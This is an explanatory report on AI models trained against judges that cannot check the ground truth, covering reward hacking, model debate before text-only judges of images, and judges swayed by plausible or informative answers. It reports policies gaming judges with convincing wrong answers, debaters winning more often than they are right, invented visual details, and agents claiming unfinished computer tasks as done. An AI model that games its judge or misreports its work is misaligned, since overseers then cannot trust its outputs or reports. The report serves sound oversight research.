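# What models learn when rewarded by judges blind to the ground truth

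## How a model is trained on verdicts, and what a judge may be unable to see

Developers train many AI models on verdicts. The model answers a question, a judge scores the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge may be a person or another model. Sometimes it can compare the answer with the ground truth, which is the fact that determines whether the answer is right, such as the correct sum or what a photograph shows. Often it cannot. A blind judge like this has to rely on how fluent the answer is, how well its steps seem to fit together and how confident it sounds. A model in training could then earn more reward by getting more answers right or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

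A judge can miss the truth only when a question has a correct answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts asking which of two short poems about a goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States. Which poem is better depends only on what readers prefer, so a judge who reports a preference has missed nothing. The question about the president has a correct answer even if the judge does not know it.

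### From verdict to reward

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy". In each round, the policy receives a question and samples several answers, which differ because it draws each next word partly at random. The judge scores each answer, and the score is the reward. An update then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The update uses only the scores, not the judge's reasons for them.

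Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer short factual questions or admit ignorance. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know". With a perfect judge, answering a question has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is right more than half the time. With any other judge, this depends on whether the judge accepts the model's answers more than half the time, which may be true of a different set of questions.

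*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of three forms of training that matter for the experiments on blind judges. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of answers to each question, 64 in that work. GRPO takes each answer's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how far the update pushes that answer's probability up or down. If a judge accepts 4 answers out of 16, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. A wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same +1.73 as a correct one. If the judge accepts all 16 answers, or none, every score equals the average and the policy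 learns nothing from that question. A further term penalises the policy for moving far from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. This slows the policy's movement towards the judge's mistakes, but it also slows real improvement.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it to replace a more laborious procedure, in which developers first fitted a separate reward model to human preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against it. DPO takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question and minimises

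−log σ(β × (d_preferred − d_rejected)).

Here d is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives an answer, minus the same logarithm for a frozen reference copy; σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1; and β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to that copy. The update widens the margin between the two answers, most strongly where the policy ranks them in the wrong order. Lambert notes that in practice both answers often become less probable, with the rejected one falling further. The preferences can come from a model instead of people. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had one model write candidate answers, judge them without seeing the correct ones, and train on pairs that ranked an answer it had accepted above one it had rejected. Developers often run DPO once on a fixed set of pairs, so the judge never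 sees the trained policy's answers. Zhou repeated the cycle, so the model later judged answers that its earlier verdicts had shaped.

Fine-tuning on approved text makes no direct use of rejected answers. In the common version, rejection sampling, the policy writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each question, a reward model ranks them, and the policy then trains to reproduce the best ones word for word. As a check, Lambert suggests fine-tuning a second copy on answers picked at random. If the judge's picks do no better, the scores probably carried no useful signal. Sometimes the judge also writes the text. Under Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises an answer against a written principle, such as whether the answer is truthful, and revises it. Developers then fine-tune on the revision, so the policy also learns to imitate any false detail the revision introduced.

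### Why anyone uses a judge that cannot check

When a program can check the answer, developers have good reason to use it instead of a judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, using GRPO with groups of 16 answers. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming, a compiler ran the code against tests. Accuracy on the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek deliberately avoided learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had observed that policies exploit the flaws of such models in large-scale training.

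Such checkers need problems with known answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give this as a main reason for using learned judges, which can score new questions and work in fields where reference answers are missing, expensive or hard to verify. Another reason is that a model's verdict costs far less than a person's. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while a model's are consistent but biased. This is a problem for training, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of answers, but a consistent error rewards the same mistake each time it occurs.

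A model may also outperform its supervisors. In that case, nobody available can write an answer key (a stored set of correct answers) at any price, and the people or weaker models in charge must assess work they could not have done. Debate is a proposal for this situation. Two models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks one.

### Kinds of blindness

The possible remedies depend on what a judge is missing. A text-only model judging a description of a photograph can't see the photograph, and no amount of reasoning will supply that evidence. The model can check whether the description contradicts itself and whether photographs usually show such things, but a description can pass both checks and still give the wrong number of people.

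A reference-free judge sees the question and the answer but has no correct answer to compare with. In many tasks it could, in principle, work out the correct answer itself, but in practice its accuracy can suffer severely. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical answers about perovskite solar cells, with and without the correct answers. Without them, the open models Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B accepted about 46% and 58% of the wrong answers, and both estimated the accuracy of the whole set at more than twice its true level. These are small models in a specialised field, and a stronger judge might do much better. But Yue and Vance found similar leniency on ordinary factual questions, where one of their judges, at its default setting, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong.

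A judge can also accept a wrong answer when it has everything it needs to check it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example about children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy's solution gets all three numbers right but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepts it. Extra evidence would hardly have helped, since the judge already had the numbers to add.

Human raters more often lack the time or skill to check an answer. Someone with a few minutes per answer cannot trace each claim in a long text to its source, and someone without expertise in the subject may not know which claims to doubt. Models can lack skill too. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models become less reliable when the questions come from a new field or level of difficulty, or when the reasoning has an unfamiliar layout. Training can make this worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues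 (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that the judge's own training data barely covered, so a judge that was competent at the start may be unreliable by the end.

### Two ways to win more acceptances

Two numbers describe a judge that either accepts or rejects. Its true-positive rate is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so

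share accepted = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

In an invented example, 40 of a model's 100 answers are right. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 36 + 18 = 54 in total. After the model is trained, the judge accepts 66. The table shows two ways the total could have risen to 66.

| | Right answers | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | All accepted | Accepted minus right |
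|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 36 | 18 | 54 | 14 |
| After: more answers are right | 60 | 54 | 12 | 66 | 6 |
| After: wrong answers convince better | 40 | 36 | 30 | 66 | 26 |

In the middle row, the judge is as good as before and the policy has improved. In the bottom row, the policy is right as often as before, but the judge's false-positive rate has risen from 30% to 50%. The reward rises from 54 to 66 in both rows, so you can't tell the two cases apart from the reward alone. The last column shows the judge–truth gap, which is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Drift is the growth of this gap during training. Zhou points out that the gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be at most 5 points for a policy that is right 95% of the time and at most 60 for the invented policy with 40 right answers.

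Acceptance can also rise because right answers become more persuasive, though in the example this could add only 4 acceptances. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers often move together. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that take in images as well as text, and attached plausible explanations to the answers they assessed. The judges rejected 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and 10.7 to 11.6 points fewer of the right ones. The share of correct verdicts fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56% and 57%, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed most of the change. Text that had the form of an explanation but no content made the judges slightly stricter, so the effect seems to depend on support specific to the answer. The experiment did not train a policy, but it shows that judges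 are swayed by text a policy can easily learn to write.

The identity also shows how much a judge rewards accuracy. If the policy turns a typical wrong answer into a typical right one, the chance of acceptance rises by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, a difference that Zhou calls discrimination. In the example, discrimination starts at 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and falls to 0.4 by the bottom row, so the judge rewards accuracy less than it did when training began. If the two rates became equal, the judge would not reward accuracy at all.

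The bottom row is a case of reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the policy does no better at the task the reward should measure. This requires no intent to deceive, because the update strengthens whatever scored well, and Wang and colleagues observe that a flawed judge may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. The general principle is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may keep scoring well on new questions, because it has become better at producing answers the judge rates highly.

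When DeepSeek trained a model with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on competitive programming fell. For the final R1 model, it used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. This is at most suggestive evidence about blind judges, because the reward model was scoring helpfulness and the decline was in a different skill.

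A cleaner test needs a record of the ground truth that neither the judge nor the policy sees. Zhou kept such a hidden answer key. To find out whether the judge or the training method was at fault, Zhou also trained a control policy with the same data and algorithm, but rewarded it for exactly matching the correct answer. By the end of training on school arithmetic, the judge accepted 94% of the answers when 20% were right. This is an extreme case of the table's bottom row, but it comes from one family of tasks, under conditions that kept the policy's accuracy low. The question to settle for each kind of judge and each kind of blindness is whether training produces more right answers or more convincing wrong ones, and under what conditions.

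## Two models that see an image argue before a judge that does not

In *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested how good a judge's verdicts are when it cannot see the image, and whether other models can learn from them. Two vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, argued for different answers to a question about an image. The judge, a language model that reads only text, relied on what they wrote about the image. Adhikari and Lapata then fine-tuned vision-language models on the judge's written reasons. The judge had no answer key, and no person labelled the training data.

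### What the judge reads

The debaters were four open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-7B-O, Molmo-7B-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. They answered 3,761 questions from three benchmarks. MME has yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether a picture shows Python code. MMMU has college-level questions from many subjects, and MathVista has mathematical questions about charts and figures.

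Each model first answered every question alone. When two models gave different answers, they debated, each defending its own. In most earlier debate experiments, researchers assigned the answers, so a model might have to argue for one it would have rejected. Adhikari and Lapata's rule avoids that, but the judge never receives questions on which the two models agree. The six possible pairs produced about 8,700 disputes, counting a question once for each pair that disagreed on it.

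Each debate had two rounds. In the first, each model listed what it observed in the image and built an argument from it. The debaters were told to include positions, colours and sizes, and that a judge who could not see the image would evaluate them. In the second round, each model replied to its opponent. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason using outputs from DeepSeek-R1. It read the question, the two answers, the arguments and each debater's general description of the image. On multiple-choice questions, it could also pick an answer that neither debater had defended.

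The judge's instructions, which draw on research into what makes an argument good, are to list each debater's observations and score them from 1 to 3 on relevance, acceptability and credibility. An observation is relevant if it counts for or against the debater's answer. It is acceptable if it makes sense and does not contradict the debater's other observations. Its credibility depends on how much detail it gives. The judge keeps only the observations that score 3 on all three criteria, checks that they do not conflict with the debater's own description of the image, and then chooses an answer.

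A false account of the image could pass all these checks if it were coherent, plausible and detailed. The consistency check compares two texts from the same model, so a mistake that appears in both looks like confirmation. The credibility score is especially worrying because a model can invent details as easily as report them. The judge is also instructed to mark down observations that come from the description instead of the image, but it can't reliably tell where an observation came from.

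Checking for coherence can still catch real mistakes. One question was whether an image showed fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. A debater counted two grey cars and one minivan, and concluded that two was less than one. Its description of the image mentioned only clouds and sky. The judge identified the missing vehicles and sided with the opponent, whose description included vehicles. But the judge had given the opponent's observations only 2 for acceptability, so under its instructions it should have discarded them too.

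In another debate, the two Molmo models disagreed about a map of the United States on which darker states had more hospital beds per person. In the first round, one wrote that Georgia was darker than New Jersey, and the other wrote the opposite. In the second round, both reversed their claims. A careful judge who can't see the map can conclude that neither model is reliable, but can't work out which state is darker.

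### How often the judge was right

For comparison, Adhikari and Lapata ran consultancy on the same disputed questions. In consultancy, one model argues for its answer and the judge questions it before deciding. The table shows the percentage of disputed questions that each model got right alone, and the percentage that the judge got right after hearing it in consultancy or debate.

| Model | Alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
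|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

Consultancy can improve on the consultant because the judge can reject the consultant's answer. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. Debate did better still, but its lead over consultancy shrank from 12.8 points for the weakest model to 0.6 for the strongest.

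Some of that lead probably comes from a second opinion, because in a debate with Molmo-7B-O the judge also reads the answer of an opponent that is usually better. Adhikari and Lapata did not test a judge that read both models' answers and descriptions without arguments, so their results can't separate the value of debate from the value of hearing two models. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the opposition itself is what helps. It compared systems in which several models discuss a question, and collaborative discussion gave more accurate answers than adversarial debate, by a wider margin on tasks with images. However, the benchmark did not test blind judges.

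The judge might also do well by siding with the stronger model. Adhikari and Lapata's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of debate's gain this could explain. Two models are equally accurate on the questions where they agree, so any difference in their overall accuracy comes from the questions they dispute. Molmo-7B-O was right on 30.7% of its disputed questions, and the difference in overall accuracy implies that its opponents were right on about 54%. A judge that always ruled against Molmo-7B-O would have gained about 23 of the 29 points that debate added.

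The same calculation works for all six pairs together:

- Picking one of the two debaters at random would have given the right answer about 42% of the time.
- Always picking the debater with the higher benchmark score would have given it about 52% of the time.
- The judge gave it about 59% of the time after a debate.

So the arguments carried information about individual questions, beyond which model was better in general. The judge also had no benchmark scores, so even identifying the stronger model from its writing would be an achievement. But one of the two debaters was right in about 84% of the disputes, so the judge picked the right answer at most about 71% of the time when a debater gave it.

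Debate offers only a small benefit to a developer who already has Qwen2.5-VL. It raised accuracy from 55.0% to 60.5% on the questions where Qwen2.5-VL and its opponent disagreed. Qwen2.5-VL disagreed with a typical opponent on about 37% of all questions, so the gain over the full benchmarks is about 2 points. When the two models differed greatly in accuracy, as Molmo-7B-O and Qwen2.5-VL did on MME, the judge was less accurate than the stronger model alone.

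Adhikari and Lapata also plotted each model's win rate against its accuracy. They call a model "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right, whether or not it intends to deceive. In this report's terms, such a model has a positive judge–truth gap. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL won much more often than it was right, and inaccurate consultants still tended to win. In debate, win rates were close to accuracy and rose with it, except that LLaVA-OneVision won less often on the benchmarks where it was more accurate.

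Part of the contrast arises because two consultants can both win on the same disputed question, while only one of two debaters can. The debaters' win rates therefore average at most 50%. Since the debaters were right about 42% of the time, the average gap between their win rate and their accuracy could not exceed about 8 points, however poor the judge was. The better evidence for debate is that more accurate debaters generally won more.

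Debate has had mixed results elsewhere too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate can beat consultancy when the judge lacks a text and the debaters cite evidence from it, but a 2024 study extending such tests to mathematics, coding and multimodal reasoning found smaller gains. Adhikari and Lapata point out that debaters in some text experiments could show the judge passages from the hidden story. Their own judge had no comparable evidence, because a model's description of part of an image is still only a claim.

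### Training on the judge's reasons

After each debate, the 32-billion-parameter model received the two descriptions and the judge's reasons for its verdict, and wrote a short explanation from them. Adhikari and Lapata call these explanations reasoning traces and used them for fine-tuning. The model's instructions were to answer "as if you can see the image" and not to mention the debaters or the judge. Each trace is about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and reads like an eyewitness account, though the model had not seen the image. One trace, for a picture of people in a boat, describes a blue umbrella as directly below a black one and partly hidden by it.

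Adhikari and Lapata fine-tuned four models to produce such traces from the image and the question. Two of the models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, had not taken part in the debates. They trained each model on disputed questions from two benchmarks and tested it on the third. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all three benchmarks and weighted by number of questions.

| Model | Before training | After consultancy traces | After debate traces |
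|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

These figures come from the published version of November 2025. In the preprint of May 2025, Adhikari and Lapata covered only the two LLaVA models and averaged scores with equal weight for each benchmark. LLaVA-1.5's average rose from 45.3% to 52.1% with debate traces and fell to 43.4% with consultancy traces. LLaVA-OneVision's rose from 63.2% to 67.5% with debate traces and to 65.0% with consultancy traces. The preprint's text gives LLaVA-OneVision's gain on MMMU as 6.3 points, but its table shows 4.7. The published version omits the 6.3-point figure and reports new results for this model, with a gain of 3.0 points. For LLaVA-1.5, both versions give the same scores on every benchmark but describe different training settings,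 so it is unclear which settings produced them.

The combined scores depend heavily on MME, which supplies 63% of the questions. Results were less favourable on MathVista, where debate traces lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 56.7% to 53.0% and consultancy traces lowered it to 47.6%. Consultancy traces also lowered Qwen2.5-VL's MathVista accuracy from 70.3% to 58.5%, although the model's combined score rose.

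It is surprising that the training helped at all, because Adhikari and Lapata extracted traces from all the disputed questions, whether or not the verdict was correct. The judge was right about 59% of the time, so about two in five debate traces must have argued for a wrong answer. The models may have learned something useful that does not depend on the verdicts, such as setting out observations before answering. They may also have learned what form an answer should take. Adhikari and Lapata saw this kind of effect while preparing the preprint, when a model trained on a mixture of MathVista and MME questions tended to learn to answer yes or no and ignore the multiple-choice format.

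The consultancy results support the same conclusion. Consultancy traces improved LLaVA-OneVision by 6.8 points, compared with 7.8 for debate traces, and Qwen2-VL by 6.9, compared with 7.5. For these models, most of the benefit did not require a debate. LLaVA-1.5 provides strong evidence for debate, since it scored 11.9 points higher with debate traces than with consultancy traces. One possible reason is that consultancy produced two traces for every dispute, one from each consultant. If the judge accepted both consultants, the traces taught opposite answers about the same image, which could have confused a weak model. Lambert's suggested check, fine-tuning a second copy on random picks, would help to show how much the verdicts themselves contributed. Here, the second copy would be trained on traces written in the same style for randomly chosen answers.

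Adhikari and Lapata also used a blind judge much more gently than reinforcement learning does. They trained models to imitate the judge's reasons and gave no reward for winning. The debaters did not change in response to the verdicts, so no model could learn which descriptions the judge tends to accept, and the experiment could not show drift. It does show that one batch of verdicts from a blind judge can yield useful training text, at least for models of this size.

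Adhikari and Lapata also did not measure whether training changed the rate of hallucination, meaning details the image does not support. Their tests scored only the final answer. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on MME rose from 74.6% to 85.4% with debate traces, which is some evidence that its yes-or-no answers about images became more reliable. But the training also taught it to write a paragraph of visual detail with each answer, and a correct "yes" can come with a wrong description of where the umbrellas are. Measuring hallucination would require checking the model's descriptions against the images before and after training.

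Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with hallucinated descriptions can lead the judge to false conclusions, and that a model can follow all the rules of debate and still be plainly wrong. They did not select or train their debaters for eloquence. Rewarding a policy for winning would push it towards eloquence, and the credibility score would encourage it to add details whether or not they were true.

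### Mistakes that both debaters make

Even a perfect judge could not correct a mistake that both models make, because they would have nothing to debate. Adhikari and Lapata's figures for MME can be used to estimate how often this happens. Every MME question has a yes-or-no answer, so when two models disagree, exactly one is right. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision disagreed on 625 of the 2,374 questions and agreed on the other 1,749. Given their overall accuracies of 82.9% and 74.6%, they must have agreed on the right answer about 1,557 times and on the wrong one about 192 times. Qwen2.5-VL made about 406 mistakes, so nearly half of them could never come up in a debate with LLaVA-OneVision.

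Adding more models helps to some extent. If one of the Molmo models correctly answered a question that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong, their debate would bring the mistake before the judge. A mistake stays hidden when all the models give the same wrong answer, which is likely to happen when an image misleads such models in general. The training data also leaves out these questions, so the procedure does not directly reinforce the shared mistakes, but it offers no way to find them.

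Two models that disagree about the answer may also make the same mistake about the image, such as describing an object that is not there. Neither has a reason to dispute the false detail, so the judge sees them agree on it, and it can end up in a trace that other models learn to imitate. Agreement is good evidence only when the models' mistakes are independent, which the judge cannot check.

A model can put an image into words without losing much of what it perceives. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) had vision-language models describe images without knowing the question, then answer from their own descriptions alone. Across four models, average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when they answered from the image. Because the comparison was with the model's own answers from the image, a description also carries the model's misperceptions. The models also wrote these descriptions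 before they had any answer to defend, while a debater chooses its observations to support one.

### Reinforcement learning, and showing the judge some evidence

Adhikari and Lapata recommend reinforcement learning as a next step. Researchers have since used it on verdicts in text debates, but by December 2026 nobody seems to have published a study that applies it to visual debates before a blind judge. The closest work lacks the most important condition, because the model that checks the claims sees the image. *Mixture of Debaters* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes a model to imitate synthetic debates about images, and that model sees the images.

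*DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does use reinforcement learning. It starts with two copies of one vision-language model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger looks at an image, writes a claim that is meant to be true, and then changes as little of it as possible to make it false. The Solver looks at the same image and decides whether each claim is true. GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, rewards the Solver for accepting the first claim and rejecting the second. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver fails and when the two claims are worded alike. Because the claims differ so little, the Solver cannot easily tell them apart by how plausible they sound, which is what blind judges fall back on.

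*DUEL* still has no answer key, so the supposedly true claim counts as true only because the Challenger was told to write a true one. If the Challenger misreads the image, a Solver that sees it correctly loses reward, and a Solver that makes the same mistake gains. Since both begin as copies of the same model, they are likely to share many mistakes. The Challenger could also gain reward by labelling a false claim as true, because an accurate Solver would then fail, and nothing in the stated reward penalises this. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless report improvements on benchmarks of mathematical, chart and general visual reasoning, so these problems did not cancel out the benefits in their runs. Access to the image ties a reward to the truth only if the labels are also right.

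Adhikari and Lapata also suggest giving the judge partial access to the image or a better way to connect arguments to visual evidence. Some debate systems give the judge the full image, as in *iMAD* (2025), where the judge is instructed to evaluate the answers against it. *Debate with Images*, by Fang, Hou and colleagues, also requires the debaters to point to their evidence. A debater can draw a box around part of the image or zoom in on it, and the judge sees the original image together with the marked regions. As with a quotation from a text, the judge can check whether the cited region supports the claim.

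Fang and colleagues gave their judge a different task from Adhikari and Lapata's. It decided whether a model's response had deceived a user about an image, for example by praising a beach while leaving out the visible pollution. Across four models, requiring debaters to show visual evidence raised agreement with human labels by 2.3 to 5.5 percentage points over debate in words alone. In a separate test with one model, raising the number of marked regions per debater from none to seven increased agreement from 71.0% to 73.9%, though agreement did not rise at every step. The gains were smaller on HallusionBench, a benchmark of visual illusions and misleading images, where visual evidence raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points over debate in words, even though Fang and colleagues used only questions that no one can answer without seeing the image.

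## Judges that are shown the image and hardly use it

A judge that has the image can check a description against it, but may not do so. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, 2026) tested how much such judges use the image by taking it away. They asked vision-language models which of two answers to a question about an image was better, and compared their choices with those human annotators had already made. A judge's image reliance score is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the annotators when it has the image, minus the share when it has only the text.

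On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 66.5% of pairs when it was shown the image and 65.5% when it wasn't, so its image reliance score was 1.0 point. Six models had image reliance scores between −1.0 and 2.9 points on this benchmark and between 1.9 and 4.0 on VL-RewardBench.

A judge with a low score may still be using the image, because the text alone may be enough to decide many of the pairs. The scores also look larger when compared with the judge's margin over random guessing, which would agree with the annotators half the time. On VL-RewardBench, the image accounted for 3.2 of the 11.1 points by which GPT-4o beat guessing. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, it accounted for only 1.0 of 16.5 points.

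### Preferring the more informative answer

One of Zou and colleagues' examples asks for the name of a park. The image shows a bench but no name. One answer points this out, while the other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on the bench. The annotators chose the first answer, but the judge chose the one with the invented name.

Zou and colleagues attribute such errors to informativeness bias, a preference for the answer that offers more explanation, facts or context, even when it is wrong. To measure it, they asked GPT-4o to pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image or considering whether the answers were correct. The bias is the judge's accuracy on pairs where the annotators preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy on the other pairs. GPT-4o scored 85.3% on the first group and 26.3% on the second, a gap of 59 points. When the more informative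 answer was the wrong choice, GPT-4o picked it almost three times in four. For four models on this benchmark, the gap ranged from 41 to 60 points.

The benchmark hid this problem because its annotators preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of pairs. A judge that always picked that answer without looking at the image would have slightly outscored GPT-4o. When Zou and colleagues balanced these pairs with ones where annotators preferred the less informative answer, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%.

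Length explains only part of the bias. Among pairs of roughly equal length, the gap was still 26 to 46 points across both benchmarks. GPT-4o also rated the informativeness of the answers it judged, so its own gap may partly reflect using similar criteria for both tasks. The other models also showed gaps, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The analysis also assumes that annotators who preferred a less informative answer did so because it was more accurate.

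The judges did use the image to some extent. It helped them more when the less informative answer was better, and removing it increased the bias by up to 18.6 points.

### Seeing correctly and judging wrongly

When Zou and colleagues asked the judge the question about the park directly, it replied that the image did not show the name. They give several such examples of a model answering correctly by itself and then, when judging, picking an answer that contradicts its own.

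*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) counts how often this happens. It defines perceptual judgment bias as a judge's failure to score a response with false visual claims below a correct one. To isolate this bias, Park, Choi and colleagues had a model change a visual detail, such as a colour, count or position, in a correct response while keeping the reasoning fluent. They then asked the judge directly about the image to check whether it had perceived the detail correctly.

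Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct response in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of cases it also got the direct question wrong, so it had probably misperceived the image. In the other 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still misjudged the responses. For Flex-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging, the figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. Better image perception would therefore fix less than half of each model's errors.

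Both judges recognised the correct response more than 80% of the time when Park and colleagues damaged the reasoning as well as the visual detail. Their accuracy was over 10 points lower when only the visual detail was wrong. A test set full of badly argued answers would overstate how well a judge notices visual errors.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* found the same split between answering and judging in newer models. On a set of easy questions, 14 judges answered 93% correctly on their own. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 77% when the answers came with a persuasive argument. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the questions correctly, yet its rejection rate for wrong answers was 7.2 points lower when they came with arguments.

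### Do newer judges look harder?

Much of the evidence so far comes from old or small models. Zou and colleagues' judges included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.2 and several LLaVA models, and Park and colleagues' base judges had 4 to 7 billion parameters. Stronger judges do better but still have the weakness.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as judges on more than 4,000 altered outputs. Some were generated images, and the others were answers to questions about images, with errors such as a labrador in place of a dalmatian, or a book on a table instead of under it. Human reviewers checked whether each error deserved a lower score. When the judges scored one answer at a time, the error left the score unchanged in 25–48% of cases, depending on the judge and its instructions. When they compared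 the altered answer with the original, they failed to choose the original in 12–23% of cases.

The single-answer scores may be even less informative than this suggests. Khan and colleagues also made harmless changes, such as paraphrases, that should not have affected the score. With plain instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score after 68% of the harmful changes, but also after 57% of the harmless ones. These figures count changes in either direction, so the judge may still have lowered its scores more often for real errors. But a changed score is poor evidence that the judge detected a particular error. At other times, the judge mentioned the error in its written justification but left the score unchanged. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it generally made the pairwise comparisons worse.

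*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* includes a direct test of whether newer judges use the image, in which a blank image replaced the real one. Judges became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type, so they do use the image, at least to some extent. But even with the real image and no explanation to mislead them, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected only 62% of the wrong answers in the main test and GPT-5.4 only 35%. Lack of ability accounts for some of this, since GPT-5.4 answered only 59% of the questions in that test correctly. Adding plausible explanations lowered the rejection rate of every judge except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, though Luna did accept more wrong answers with explanations on a separate set of images.

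Results from the same work suggest caution about asking debaters to mark the evidence, as Fang and colleagues did. On questions about objects in photographs, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 57.5% when they saw one. When a red box marked the object that the answer named, they rejected only 50.3%. The box accurately marked a real object, but that object was the wrong answer. In Fang and colleagues' debates, an opponent could at least dispute what a marked region showed.

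Screenshots raise a similar problem. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 27 judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, decide whether an AI agent had completed a computer task. The judges saw the last five screenshots and the agent's record of its thoughts and actions. Showing them three screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the agent's text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts.

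Sun and colleagues always left at least one screenshot, and one may often be enough, so this does not show that the judges ignored the screen. The text also included the agent's actions, which are useful evidence. The judges' mistakes are better evidence that they neglected the screen. In about two-thirds of these mistakes, the judge accepted an unfinished task, and judges often missed failures when the agent claimed success in its closing text. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 89.7% of all cases but in only 69.7% of a hard subset, where many failed runs read like successful ones. Rejecting every run in that subset would have scored about 70%.

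### Making the judge check before it chooses

A judge that can answer a question may still not use its answer when judging. Zou and colleagues tested having the judge answer first and then compare the candidates with what it wrote. This reduced informativeness bias but also slightly reduced GPT-4o's overall accuracy. Short answers leave out many details, and the judge tended to reject candidates for including true details that its own answer lacked. Giving GPT-4o its own caption of the image did not help either.

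Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, starts from the candidate answers instead. The judge checks both against the image, corrects what is false and removes what the image does not support. If a candidate identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747 and the image shows only that it is an airliner, the judge writes "a commercial airliner" and notes that it can't confirm the model. It then merges the two corrected answers into one and compares the original candidates with the result, so that every detail in them has a counterpart to check it against.

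The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge in per cent, with the informativeness bias in percentage points.

| Method | All pairs | More informative answer is better | Less informative answer is better | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Compare with own answer | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 |
| Compare with corrected answer | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

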